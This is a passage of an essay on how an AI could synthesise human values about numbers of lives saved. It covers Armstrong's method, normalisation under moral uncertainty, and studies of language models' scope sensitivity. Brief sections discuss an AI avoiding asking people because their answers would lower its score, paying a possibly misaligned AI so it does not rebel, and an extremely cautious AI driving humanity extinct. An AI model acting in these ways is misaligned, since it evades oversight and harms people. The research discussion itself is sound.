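Suppose three people reflect carefully and settle on exponents of 0.02, 0.5 and 1. All three prefer saving 200,000 lives to saving 2,000 when both are certain. Now suppose an AI must choose between saving 2,000 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 200,000. If the three people maximise expected utility, the one with an exponent of 1 wants the AI to gamble at any probability above 1 per cent. The one with an exponent of 0.5 requires more than 10 per cent, and the one with an exponent of 0.02 requires more than about 91 per cent. Between 1 and about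 91 per cent, they disagree about whether the AI should gamble.

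## Preferences about one's own preferences

People may never finish reflecting, so a learner could instead infer what they already think of their own preferences. Someone who feels little more for a million strangers than for one may wish they felt more for the million, or may be relieved that they don't. Both attitudes express meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to weigh them.

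Someone's current meta-preferences can differ from those they would endorse after ideal reflection. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Wanting to want* compares two imaginary people. Larry, who is gay, wishes he weren't, because he believes homosexuality is wrong. Mimi, a heroin addict, wishes she didn't want heroin, because it gets in the way of other things she cares about. Larry's wish would disappear if he stopped believing that homosexuality is wrong, but Mimi's doesn't seem to depend on a mistaken belief. Like Larry, a donor might want to care less about distant strangers only because she wrongly believes that aid never reaches them.

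Idealising preferences can also go too far. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong, who co-developed the theorem about planners and rewards, imagined repeatedly turning himself into the more compassionate person he wished to be. In this scenario, he came to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally removed humans because they can damage mountains. To avoid this, Armstrong wants an AI's objective to stay close to the preferences and meta-preferences people have today.

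### Armstrong's method

In 2019, Armstrong published "Research Agenda v0.9", a plan for building a utility function from one person's conflicting preferences. It has five main steps:

1. **Find partial preferences.** People think about small parts of the world and judge one situation better than another, with everything else staying the same. For example, someone might prefer seeing a film with a friend to seeing it alone. A learner would look for these judgements with short questions that lead the person as little as possible.
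2. **Generalise them.** The learner groups similar judgements and extends them to cases the person hasn't considered. The film example might become a preference for company.
3. **Scale and weight them.** In the version Armstrong describes in the interview, the best possible outcome for each preference scores 1 and the average outcome scores 0. The learner then weights each preference by how strongly the person holds it.
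4. **Apply meta-preferences.** These raise or lower the weights of other preferences.
5. **Combine everything.** By default, the learner adds up preferences about the world. It combines preferences about the person's own identity more cautiously, so that a large gain on one can't make up for a heavy loss on another. Strong meta-preferences can change these defaults.

Armstrong gives an example of the fourth step in *Synthesising divergent preferences* (2019). Someone is vaguely drawn to adding up everyone's welfare, also cares about equality, and likes simple theories. Their preference for simplicity gives extra weight to adding up welfare, but not enough to override their concern for equality. Under the resulting utility function, slightly more inequality is acceptable in exchange for much more welfare, but maximising either welfare or equality by ruthlessly sacrificing the other is not.

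The method gets around the no-free-lunch result by using people's thoughts as well as their behaviour. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these thoughts as preferences is itself a normative assumption.

If the shoppers in the bird survey pictured a single oil-soaked bird, the first step would yield a preference about one bird and none about 200,000. The shape of the curve would then depend on how the learner generalised. Armstrong thinks contradictions between preferences are fairly easy to deal with, and the hard cases are those where people have no preference yet.

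One of Armstrong's rules that is especially relevant to large numbers of lives is that preferences about extreme situations should get less weight, because the concepts people use may break down there. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compares this to physicists giving up the ether, a substance they had thought filled space, and having to find a new framework and extend their old results into it.

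Under this rule, someone's refusal to gamble with 10¹⁰⁰ lives would have little effect on how an AI valued ordinary rescues. But such refusals are among the main evidence that people's values have a ceiling. A learner that discounted them and extended a nearly linear curve from ordinary rescues could learn a fanatical objective. Armstrong's partial remedy is to make the AI slightly averse to situations so strange that people's preferences about them are unclear.

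The other rule is that a weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong preference. Someone's vague wish to follow a formal standard shouldn't cancel their love for a particular person, and a mild wish to be consistent about numbers shouldn't cancel their concern for a child in front of them.

Armstrong accepts that disapproving of one's own scope insensitivity is a valid meta-preference. But he thinks people can consistently correct it for existing people and keep it when deciding whether to create new ones. A learner might therefore need one value curve for rescuing people and another for creating them.

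### A toy example

Suppose Ana would give $100 to save one child she can see and $200 to save a million. The example below uses invented weights to show how her meta-preferences could affect an AI's objective. She has three partial preferences, each scaled so that saving no children scores 0 and saving a million scores about 1.

| Partial preference | Value of saving n children | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
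| Help the child I can see | n/(n + 1) | 6 |
| Help more children, though each adds less | log₁₀(1 + n)/6 | 3 |
| Count every child equally | n/1,000,000 | 1 |

Ana also has two meta-preferences. She wants to be consistent, which she takes to mean counting every child equally. A consistency wish of strength c adds c to the weight of equal counting and subtracts c from the weight of helping the visible child. She also doesn't want strangers' needs to consume her life. A self-protection wish of strength d subtracts d from the weights of the two preferences that have no ceiling. As in Armstrong's earlier proposal, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), no weight can fall below zero.

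The table lists the final weights in the same order as above and gives the value of each rescue as a multiple of the value of saving one child.

| Consistency (c) | Self-protection (d) | Final weights | Saving a million | Saving a billion | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 6, 3, 1 | 3.2 | 321 | Flat at first, eventually linear |
| 6 | 3 | 0, 0, 4 | 1 million | 1 billion | Linear |
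| 1 | 2 | 5, 1, 0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | Diminishing, no ceiling |
| 1 | 3 | 5, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | Bounded |

With the linear weights, an AI would choose any chance above one in a million of saving a million children over saving one child for certain. With the diminishing weights, the chance would have to be above 42.5 per cent, and with the bounded weights, above 50 per cent.

The first row shows a problem with adding preferences. Equal counting has only a tenth of the total weight, but it provides 99 per cent of the value of saving a billion children. Armstrong prefers to keep weak preferences rather than discard them, because they make little difference to most decisions. That works here for rescues of up to a million, but in a sum, a linear preference with any positive weight eventually outweighs preferences that level off. A reader of *Synthesising divergent preferences* raised a similar problem.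 If an AI adds up a thousand preferences that should each score between 0 and 1, and an error lets one of them reach a million, the AI will pursue that one. Armstrong agreed and said he thought a smooth minimum was better than a sum.

A smooth minimum stays close to the lowest score. One common formula for two scores, a and b, is −ln(e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ). Suppose Ana's own life scores 1. If the score for strangers' lives rises from 10 to 1,000, the combined score rises by only about 0.0001. An AI using this formula would therefore be almost indifferent between two rescues that didn't affect Ana's own life, even if one saved more people. A sum would avoid this problem, but it could let strangers' needs consume her life.

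Ana's wish not to be consumed is probably about how much strangers may take from her, not about how much their lives matter. An AI could respect it by never taking more than a tenth of her income, while counting every child equally when it chooses between rescues. A utility function can include such a limit because, as Armstrong notes, it can represent a rule by scoring 1 when the rule is obeyed and 0 when it is broken. Ana's two meta-preferences conflicted in the table only because both changed the weights on children's lives.

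### Wanting to want to help more

One reader of Wei Dai's post on multiplying and dividing suggested a way to choose between the two. Judging by their own behaviour, the reader often didn't want to help strangers, but wished they wanted to. They noticed no wish to want to help less. If most people are like this, a learner has some reason to multiply up from people's concern for one person instead of dividing down from their concern for a million.

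The evidence for this asymmetry is thin. It comes mainly from one person's introspection, though some other readers said they divided as Dai does. People may also exaggerate their wish to be generous because others approve of it. Dai's readers also discussed the worry of becoming too generous. One had been troubled for years by a religious tract about a man who couldn't justify spending even the bare minimum on himself while others were starving. Someone who fears ending up like him may want to be a little more generous, but within a firm limit.

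Even if the asymmetry is common, wanting to help more doesn't imply wanting to count every life equally. Ana could change her valuations in several ways.

| What Ana wants | One child | A million children | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | $100 | $200 | 0.05 |
| To give twice as much | $200 | $400 | 0.05 |
| To respond more to numbers | $100 | $10,000 | 0.33 |
| To count every child equally | $100 | $100 million | 1 |

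In each of the last three rows, Ana wants to help more, but value is proportional to the number of children only in the last row. The asymmetry is therefore evidence against dividing down, but it doesn't show how steeply value should rise with the number of children. A learner would have to ask Ana whether she wants every child to count equally, or rely on the moral argument for proportional value.

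A preference learner would also need to find out whether Ana wants to become a more generous person or wants more children to survive. Armstrong makes a similar distinction between wanting to understand black holes and wanting somebody to understand them. As with warm glow, an AI that rescued the children itself could satisfy only her wish for them to survive.

### Choosing the weights

Armstrong says he could not find an intrinsically good way to put preferences on a common scale, and the choice of scale can matter a great deal. The toy example set each preference to about 1 when a million children are saved. If we instead set each to 1 when 8 billion people are saved, and keep the original weights of 6, 3 and 1, saving a billion people is worth only 2.9 times as much as saving one person, rather than 321 times.

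Measuring how strongly people react to examples can't overcome scope insensitivity, as Armstrong points out in the discussion of *Synthesising divergent preferences*, though it might be a more natural method. Ana reacts strongly to one child and only slightly more strongly to a million, so the weights would reproduce the flat curve. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences* (2019), Armstrong suggests copying how people trade preferences off against each other, with meta-preferences limiting what happens in very unfamiliar situations. This would have the same problem for Ana unless her meta-preferences also changed her trade-offs in ordinary cases.

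Armstrong's defence is that the weights don't have to be exactly right. If someone is undecided between maximising total welfare and maximising average welfare, an AI that weighted the two views equally could create a very different future from one that split the weight 45 to 55. But Armstrong argues that if the person would accept the equal split, they should accept the other too. Ana might likewise accept either the diminishing or the bounded curve, since they lead to similar choices in ordinary rescues. She is less likely to accept both the linear and the bounded curves. With the linear curve, the AI would let the child in front of her die for a one-in-900,000 chance of saving a million others, while with the bounded curve it would save that child and turn down a 49 per cent chance of saving the million.

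Meta-preferences may also be a poor guide to the right weights. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that people often make statements about how to reason that would be disastrous for an AI to carry out. Ana might sincerely say she wants perfect consistency without realising it could cost her all her savings. Dai worried that many people's meta-preferences seem terrible, and Armstrong replied that he would then give more weight to their ordinary preferences. This would require somebody to decide which meta-preferences are terrible.

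### If there is no true preference to find

Armstrong is convinced that people have no true values for a learner to find, and that different assumptions about the same person lead to different values. He therefore describes his method as synthesising a utility function, not learning one. If he is right, nobody can check whether Ana's exponent should be 0.05 or 0.33, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

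A learner could still misjudge Ana by wrongly assuming that she had noticed the number of children, or by overlooking her strong wish to keep most of her income. A utility function that ignored either fact would be a worse synthesis of her preferences than one that accounted for both, even if several such functions were equally good.

Dai was less sure that there are no true values, and pointed out that philosophy can make progress. If it does, an AI that had already fixed Ana's exponent might be stuck with a mistake. Ana might also reject whatever the AI told her she wanted, just because it came from a machine. Armstrong expects most people to do this. His method has no way to represent that reaction, though he thinks involving people in building the utility function might help.

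### Is a single utility function the right target?

Armstrong doesn't think people have utility functions. He wants an AI to have one because other kinds of preferences tend to drift and can make an agent's outcome depend on the order of its choices.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that a utility function is often the wrong target, partly because people can't always rank two options. For example, someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a richer country with no political freedom may prefer neither, without thinking the two are equally good.

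Ana might be undecided between saving the child she can see and taking a 10 per cent chance of saving a million others. If she thought the two were equally good, raising the chance to 11 per cent should make her choose the gamble. If she couldn't compare them, she might still be undecided. A utility function gives each option a number, so an AI using one would always choose the same option unless the numbers were equal, even though Ana had no preference.

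Gaps like this don't have to lead an agent to make circular choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. This weakens Armstrong's case for a utility function, but an AI would still need some way to act when Ana has no preference.

A utility function also leaves out people's reasons. De Font-Reaulx (2025) explains in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that it can represent how much someone values being vaccinated, but not that they value it because they want to avoid flu. Suppose Ana gives $200 to help a million children because that is all she can afford, while Ben gives the same amount because he cares little about how many children are helped. A learner could fit the same curve to both, but Ana would want an AI spending public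 money to respond much more to the number of people helped than Ben would. A learner that recorded their reasons could predict this difference.

Eckersley also argues against giving a general AI a utility function, because some goals can't be reduced to one another. He cites theorems in ethics that seem to show that no formal definition of what is good for a population can satisfy all our strong moral intuitions.

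Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles and are agreed by the people the systems affect, rather than match anyone's preferences. They accept that a single numerical objective can work for narrow tasks in which people will trade their values off against each other. Role-specific standards would separate Ana's two meta-preferences more cleanly than adding up weights. A system that managed her donations could respect her limit on giving, while one that allocated ambulances could count every patient equally, whatever Ana gives to charity.

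But people setting a standard for ambulances or flood defences would still have to decide how much more it matters to save 200,000 people than 2,000. If they judged each project separately, the value they assigned could barely rise with the number of people saved, as in the bird survey. Even after comparing projects side by side and hearing from the people at risk, they might not agree to count every life equally.

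## How a learner should act while it is unsure which reading is right

A learner may study people's choices, considered answers and meta-preferences and still not know whether people value lives linearly or up to a ceiling. It can give each reading a credence, the probability it assigns to that reading being right. It can then score every option under both readings, weight the scores by the credences, and choose the option with the highest average. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. The result depends on how the learner converts the units of one reading into those of the other.

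### Why averaging is not neutral

Suppose a learner gives 1 per cent credence to a linear reading, on which saving n lives is worth n, and 99 per cent to a bounded reading, on which it is worth k(1 − e^(−n/k)), where k is one billion. Saving one life is worth almost exactly 1 on both readings. The learner must choose between saving a million people for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹⁵.

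| | A million for certain | One-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear reading (1% credence) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Bounded reading (99% credence) | 999,500 | 1,000 |
| Average | 999,505 | 10,000,990 |

The gamble scores about ten times as high as the certain rescue, although the learner is 99 per cent sure that the gamble is worth only a thousandth as much. Nearly all of the gamble's score comes from the linear reading, and the learner would gamble whenever it gave that reading a probability above about 0.1 per cent.

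If both readings are instead rescaled so that saving nobody scores 0 and saving 10¹⁵ people scores 1, the gamble scores one in a million on both. The certain rescue scores only one in a billion on the linear reading but about one in a thousand on the bounded reading, so its credence-weighted average score is about 990 times the gamble's. The AI would then gamble only if its credence in linear value were above about 99.9 per cent.

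The two calculations use the same beliefs about people but different scales for value. One life counts equally on both readings under the per-life scale, but under the zero-to-one scale it counts a million times as much on the bounded reading as on the linear one. Other scales give results in between. For example, if the two readings are scaled to agree on the value of saving 10¹² people, the AI gambles when its credence in linear value is above 50 per cent.

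Choosing a scale reopens the dispute about whether to multiply up or divide down. The per-life scale matches the readings at one child, on the grounds that a donor who would give $100 to save one child would presumably do so whichever reading is right. This assumes that the donor's answer about one child is the reliable one. Someone who trusted the answer about a million children would match the readings at a million instead.

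### Giving each reading an equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate the same problem with average utilitarianism and total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. If the two theories agree about the stakes in a world of one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real decision, even for someone who thinks it much less likely to be true. If they agree about a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines almost every decision instead.

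MacAskill and colleagues want a scale on which theories with equal credence have equal influence. They argue that zero-to-one scaling does not achieve this. In their example, Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. On a zero-to-one scale, the lie is as bad under the absolute theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth. The absolute theory has this influence because it puts nearly all options into two groups, permitted and forbidden, at opposite ends of its range.

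Their alternative, variance normalisation, divides each theory's scores by the standard deviation of those scores across the options. The standard deviation measures how far a theory is from giving every option the same score, in which case it would have no influence. One could object that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If linear value implies enormous stakes, perhaps the average should reflect them.

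The choice also depends on which options the learner includes when scaling the scores. If it includes only the certain rescue and the gamble, scaling puts their scores equally far apart on both readings, and the learner follows the reading with more than half the credence. But MacAskill and colleagues show that scaling each decision separately can lead to circular choices. They prefer to measure the spread over all the options a decision-maker might face, weighted by how likely each seemed before any evidence came in.

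How often an AI expects options that would save vast numbers of people therefore matters a great deal. Suppose nearly all of its options would save between zero and a million people, with every number in that range equally likely, while a tiny fraction would save 10¹⁵.

| Fraction of options that would save 10¹⁵ people | Credence in linear value above which the AI gambles |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% |
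| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 10% |
| 1 in 10¹² | 78% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% |

Variance normalisation divides the scores on each reading by their spread. If the AI expects more options involving vast numbers of lives, scores on the linear reading spread more widely, so each life counts for less after the division. The method therefore replaces an arbitrary scale with one that depends on a guess about options nobody has seen.

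An example in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) illustrates another drawback of measuring the spread over only the available options. Abdullah must choose a grant and is unsure whether animals matter morally.

| Grant | Value if animals count | Value if only humans count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
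| Eradicating a disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah gives both theories equal credence and considers only the first three grants, variance normalisation favours eradicating the disease. If he adds the rat research, it favours cash. Nobody would choose the rat research, but its score of −50 widens the spread on the theory that counts animals, so normalisation shrinks the differences between the other grants on that theory.

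Abdullah could solve this by leaving out any grant that is worse than another on both theories. But Armstrong writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no acceptable method is wholly independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying. Lying would matter if the readings came from different people, who could exaggerate their views to gain influence. Armstrong, who worked on normalisation with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, judges that the search for a principled method failed in a certain sense.

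### Bargaining between the readings

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine a method that needs no common scale. Imagine a negotiator for each theory, and ask what deal the two would reach. The Nash bargaining solution selects the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the option's values on the two theories, d₁ and d₂ are the values of a fallback if the negotiators fail to agree, and p₁ and p₂ are the credences. Rescaling one theory multiplies the result for every option by the same factor, so the winner stays the same.

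In the rescue example, suppose the fallback is as bad for each negotiator as the option they like less. If q is the probability that the AI gambles, the product is proportional to q^0.01 × (1 − q)^0.99. This is highest when q is 0.01, so the AI would take the gamble with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise make the certain rescue. If the fallback is instead to save nobody, the probability of gambling falls to about 0.9 per cent.

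People who are unsure which of two charities is better often like to split their donation, and bargaining can support that. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that it equally supports giving everything to one charity chosen by a weighted coin toss, which most of these donors would probably dislike.

The outcome also depends on whether the AI bargains over its decisions separately or together. In another of their examples, Jenny gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Utilitarianism slightly favours the killing and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours the homeless. If the negotiators consider the choices separately, Jenny tosses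 a coin for each. If they consider them together, each negotiator gives way on the choice where it has less at stake, so Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. No AI could bargain over all its decisions at once, so somebody would have to choose how to group them.

Bargaining is less prone to fanaticism than averaging, but doesn't avoid it completely. A theory with 1 per cent credence can still fully determine the choice if the fallback would be terrible according to the likelier theory and only slightly bad according to the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of averaging is better than bargaining, and think the strongest objection to this conclusion concerns fanaticism.

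### Acting on the likeliest reading

An AI could act on whichever reading is most likely, without using scales or negotiators. If it had 99 per cent credence in the bounded reading, it would make the certain rescue. But if it had 40 per cent credence in linear value, 30 per cent in a curve with k at one billion and 30 per cent in a curve with k at two billion, it would act on linear value, even though it has 60 per cent credence that value has a ceiling. Counting the two bounded curves as one reading would reverse its decision.

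Acting on the more probable reading also ignores how much is at stake. With 51 per cent credence in the bounded reading and 49 per cent in linear value, the AI would save 10 billion people for certain rather than take a 99.99 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁵. That choice gains the equivalent of about 55,000 lives if the bounded reading is right, but loses almost 10¹⁵ if the linear reading is right.

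A learner might combine the readings by using linear value for ordinary rescues and the bounded curve for vast ones. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that when credences change with the context, averaging across theories may favor an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose an AI uses only the linear reading up to 10 billion lives and only the bounded reading beyond that. It values 10 billion lives at 10 billion, but 11 billion lives at just under one billion. It would therefore rather save 10 billion people than 11 billion, although both readings rank saving 11 billion higher.

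### Trading influence between possible futures

Wei Dai has suggested that different moral views could trade influence across possible universes. The argument concerns astronomical waste, the value lost if a civilisation fails to use the universe's resources to create good lives. Dai writes in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that our universe may hold so little of this potential value that a total utilitarian should once have agreed to trade influence here for influence in much larger universes. It might then be rational to act as if that deal had been made.

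A learner could apply the same reasoning to bounded and linear value. Suppose it gives them equal credence and thinks the future is equally likely to be small or large.

| | Small future | Large future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe option | 2 billion lives for certain | 10 billion lives for certain |
| Gamble | 50% chance of 10 billion lives | 50% chance of 10¹⁵ lives |
| Chance that the AI gambles, without a trade | 50% | 50% |
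| Chance that the AI gambles, after a trade | 0% | 80% |

On the linear reading, the trade loses an expected 1.5 billion lives if the future is small and gains 150 trillion if it is large. On the bounded reading, it gains the equivalent of about 182 million lives if the future is small and loses about 150 million if it is large. Both readings therefore favour the trade. But if the future is small, the AI must act as though it had no credence in linear value.

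Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument, and it is even less convincing for a preference learner. A trade between two people can serve the interests of both, but the two readings are competing accounts of what the same people want. If the AI found itself in the small future and then learned that people do count every life equally, keeping the deal would benefit nobody.

### Asking people before acting

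All these methods take the learner's credences as given, but the learner could also try to improve them by asking people. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the argument that advanced AI systems should treat human values as uncertain instead of assuming that their own objective is complete. Researchers have formalised this idea as assistance games, in which an AI has to cooperate with people without fully knowing their preferences.

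Even the decision to ask which reading is right depends on the scale the AI uses. Suppose that asking would reveal the answer for certain. An AI that uses the per-life scale would value the answer as much as saving about 989,000 people, because there is a 99 per cent chance that the answer would prevent a bad gamble. An AI that uses the zero-to-one scale already plans to make the certain rescue, so it would value the answer at only about ten lives. If 10,000 people would die while the AI waited for the answer, the AI with the per-life scale would wait and the AI with the zero-to-one scale would not.

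Real answers may also contain the error the learner is trying to detect. Suppose people refuse the gamble 95 per cent of the time whichever reading is right, because even those who count every life equally fail to grasp the size of 10¹⁵. A thousand refusals should then leave the learner's credence in linear value unchanged at 1 per cent. But if the learner wrongly assumes that people who count lives equally would refuse only half the time, ten refusals cut that credence to about 0.002 per cent, even though they are no evidence against linear value.

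The learner can learn more from questions that people can answer without a feeling for large numbers. It could show people rescues side by side, leave risk out of the choices, or ask whether they want every stranger's life to count the same. It could also ask how much of a public budget an AI may spend on projects with a small chance of a large benefit. The answer can guide the AI by showing what people will permit, even if it reveals little about how much they value the 200,000th life.

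An AI that knew people's answers were biased might prefer not to ask. On the per-life scale, the gamble scores about 10 million and the certain rescue about one million. If the AI expects people to choose the certain rescue whichever reading is right, and has to obey them, asking will cut its expected score by nine-tenths. Its designers would therefore need to require it to ask before certain kinds of decision, rather than letting it calculate each time whether asking is worthwhile.

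The AI wouldn't need approval for every rescue. In a choice between saving 2,000 people for certain and a chance of saving 200,000, it should gamble if the chance of success is above 1 per cent under the linear reading, or 1.0001 per cent under the bounded one. It could act alone in cases like this and seek approval before gambling with a billion lives. But this works only because the bounded reading's ceiling is so high. Under reading A of the bird survey, 2,000 is already close to the ceiling, so the required probability would be 98 per cent and the choice of reading would change many everyday decisions.

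Keeping choices reversible helps when an AI can easily correct its mistakes. For example, it could fund proven flood defences this year and hold back some money while people consider a riskier scheme. But when people are already drowning, waiting leads to deaths that can't be undone.

### Putting the ceiling on the AI's own gains

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes limiting how much an AI wants for itself, rather than how much it values lives. It recommends training AIs towards the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's own wealth in dollars. This function has the same shape as the bounded reading, but nears its ceiling at a few hundred dollars. Such an AI would prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe. Even if it had learned the wrong objective, people could pay it a small wage to cooperate instead of rebelling.

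An AI could have this attitude to its own money and still count every life equally, but the two may be hard to separate in practice. If an AI cares only about human welfare, and every dollar buys the same amount of welfare, then caution about dollars implies caution about welfare. Forethought expects training in caution about resources to shape what an AI ultimately values. Training meant to prevent rebellion could therefore lead the AI to put a ceiling on the value of lives, even though nobody had inferred that ceiling from people.

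The curve also has no floor, so each further loss counts for more than the one before. If we extended the bounded reading to deaths in the same way, 10 billion deaths would count about 22,000 times as much as all the good the AI could ever do. The AI would then reject any plan with more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance of that many deaths, whatever the benefits. Forethought warns against giving this kind of caution to an AI that simply maximises welfare. In its most extreme example, the AI might drive humanity extinct to rule out an even worse fate. Forethought recommends that rules, laws and human instructions constrain any concern the AI has for welfare.

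Forethought also argues that an AI would have little reason to abandon such a curve on reflection, since the curve satisfies the standard axioms and the usual arguments from repeated gambles don't apply to it. This stability is useful in a safeguard, but it also means that an AI with a mistaken ceiling on the value of lives would be unlikely to correct it through reasoning.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four language models from the Qwen and Gemma families on written descriptions of a character with this attitude to money. Although one trait in the descriptions begins "I am risk-averse, not timid", the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the intended degree of caution. In the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to choices about computing time and more weakly to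 choices about saving lives. Training an AI to be careful with money can therefore change how much risk it takes with lives, and developers would have to measure by how much.

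## What current language models have learned about numbers of lives and sums of money

A language model first learns to predict human writing, and developers then train it further on people's ratings and example answers (post-training). A model could acquire human scope insensitivity at either stage. When current models rate one sum of money at a time, their ratings change very little as the sum grows, but this insensitivity mostly disappears when they choose between small gambles. The evidence on lives is harder to interpret.

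### Rating sums of money

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine post-trained models to rate, from −50 to 50, how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12. They ran each model 30 times and fitted a power law to the ratings, like the one fitted to the bird survey. The exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. With an exponent of 0.37, the rating for winning £12 is about 4.5 times the rating for winning £0.20, although it is 60 times as much money. With an exponent of 0.01, the rating is only 4 per cent higher. A standard estimate for people, based on their choices between gambles, is 0.88.

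Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people doing the same kind of task rate them about equally strongly, so the models weren't simply copying people. Marks and Vollberg's older data from a base model, which has had no post-training, gave an exponent of about 0.07. This suggests that at least some of the flatness comes from human writing and not from raters.

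These exponents are weak evidence of how much the models value money. A model shown only one amount has no information about the other amounts the scale must cover. If £1 million scored 50, a proportional score for £12 would be 0.0006, so anyone leaving room for large sums would have to flatten the scale.

Marks and Vollberg therefore tested two of the models in two further conditions. In one, the model rated amounts one by one but could see its earlier ratings. In the other, it rated all the amounts in a single list. The table gives the results for gains. If ratings were proportional to money, £12 would feel 60 times as good as £0.20.

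| What the model could see | Kimi K2.5: exponent | Kimi K2.5: £12 compared with £0.20 | GPT-5 nano: exponent | GPT-5 nano: £12 compared with £0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One amount | 0.20 | 2.3 times as good | 0.16 | 1.9 times |
| Its earlier ratings | 0.56 | 9.9 times | 0.34 | 4.0 times |
| All amounts in a list | 0.96 | 51 times | 0.98 | 55 times |

Judging the amounts side by side removed nearly all the curvature from the models' ratings. It often has a similar but weaker effect on people. The list may exaggerate the effect, because a model can produce the ratings by rescaling the amounts. But the exponents also rose in the middle condition, where the models still gave one rating at a time. The pattern was the same when the amounts were percentage changes in a share price.

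A developer who has a language model score rescue plans one at a time could get scores that barely change with the number of lives saved, as human raters' scores might.

### Choosing between gambles

The same models also chose between a certain amount and a 50/50 gamble. If Kimi K2.5 had followed the ratings it gave amounts in isolation, it would have taken a certain 40p over an even chance of £12. But Kimi K2.5 and four other models took the gamble in at least 94 per cent of trials when its average payout was higher than the certain amount, and in at most 10 per cent when it was lower.

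The other four were less consistent. GPT-4o mini gambled more than half the time even when the gamble paid less on average, while Llama 4 Maverick seldom gambled. When the gamble's average payout equaled the certain amount, most models took the certain amount, so they showed some caution.

The flat ratings therefore had little influence on most models' choices. This may be because a choice always puts two options side by side, which also made the ratings less flat. The experiment can't show whether the models have one scale of value for rating and another for choosing.

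It also can't show whether they value each extra pound less as sums grow. The most they could win was £12, and at such small stakes someone with logarithmic utility and ordinary savings would also choose by average payout.

### Paying for cleaner rivers

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a survey much closer to the one about oil ponds. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a yearly tax that would improve water quality. Some versions covered only the local watershed, and others covered a region about 25 times as large that included it. The table gives the estimated willingness to pay for the same one-level improvement. The models' figures are for a household income of $75,000, and the human figures come from the original survey.

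| | Local watershed | Whole region | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $2,066 | 0.07 |
| People | $316 | $300 | −0.02 |

The two models would have the household pay much more than people would, but their answers rise almost as little as people's do with the size of the region. Some of this insensitivity is reasonable, since a household has more use for clean water nearby. Claude Sonnet 5 valued a distant watershed of the same size at only $462. At that price, 24 more watersheds would be worth about $11,000 a year, which few households on $75,000 could spare. But the rest of the region added only $308, less than the value given to a single distant watershed, which makes sense only if the value of more clean water falls steeply once the local water is clean.

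Both models nevertheless passed every scope test that Alexander and Kling could score, since scope tests don't require value to rise in proportion to quantity. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, gave the whole region a lower dollar value than the local watershed in five of eight comparisons. Alexander and Kling count this as a mistake even if people do the same, because an adviser shouldn't recommend paying less for strictly more. They also stress that passing shows a model's valuations are coherent but doesn't show that they are correct.

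Models' answers also depend on how the question is asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted for the tax in all 600 of its first trials, even at $3,000 a year. When the researchers instead asked for the highest acceptable tax, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, although the household in that version was richer. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds such conflicts in questions about flights, flats and hotel rooms, where no single set of dollar values could produce a model's average answers to several types of question.

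### Numbers of lives

The best-known measurements on lives come from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as saving a child from a terminal illness and saving an AI model from deletion, and asked which outcome the models would prefer. They asked each question several times and in both orders, because a model with no clear preference may always answer "A".

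They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their formula, the utility of outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the model picks x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

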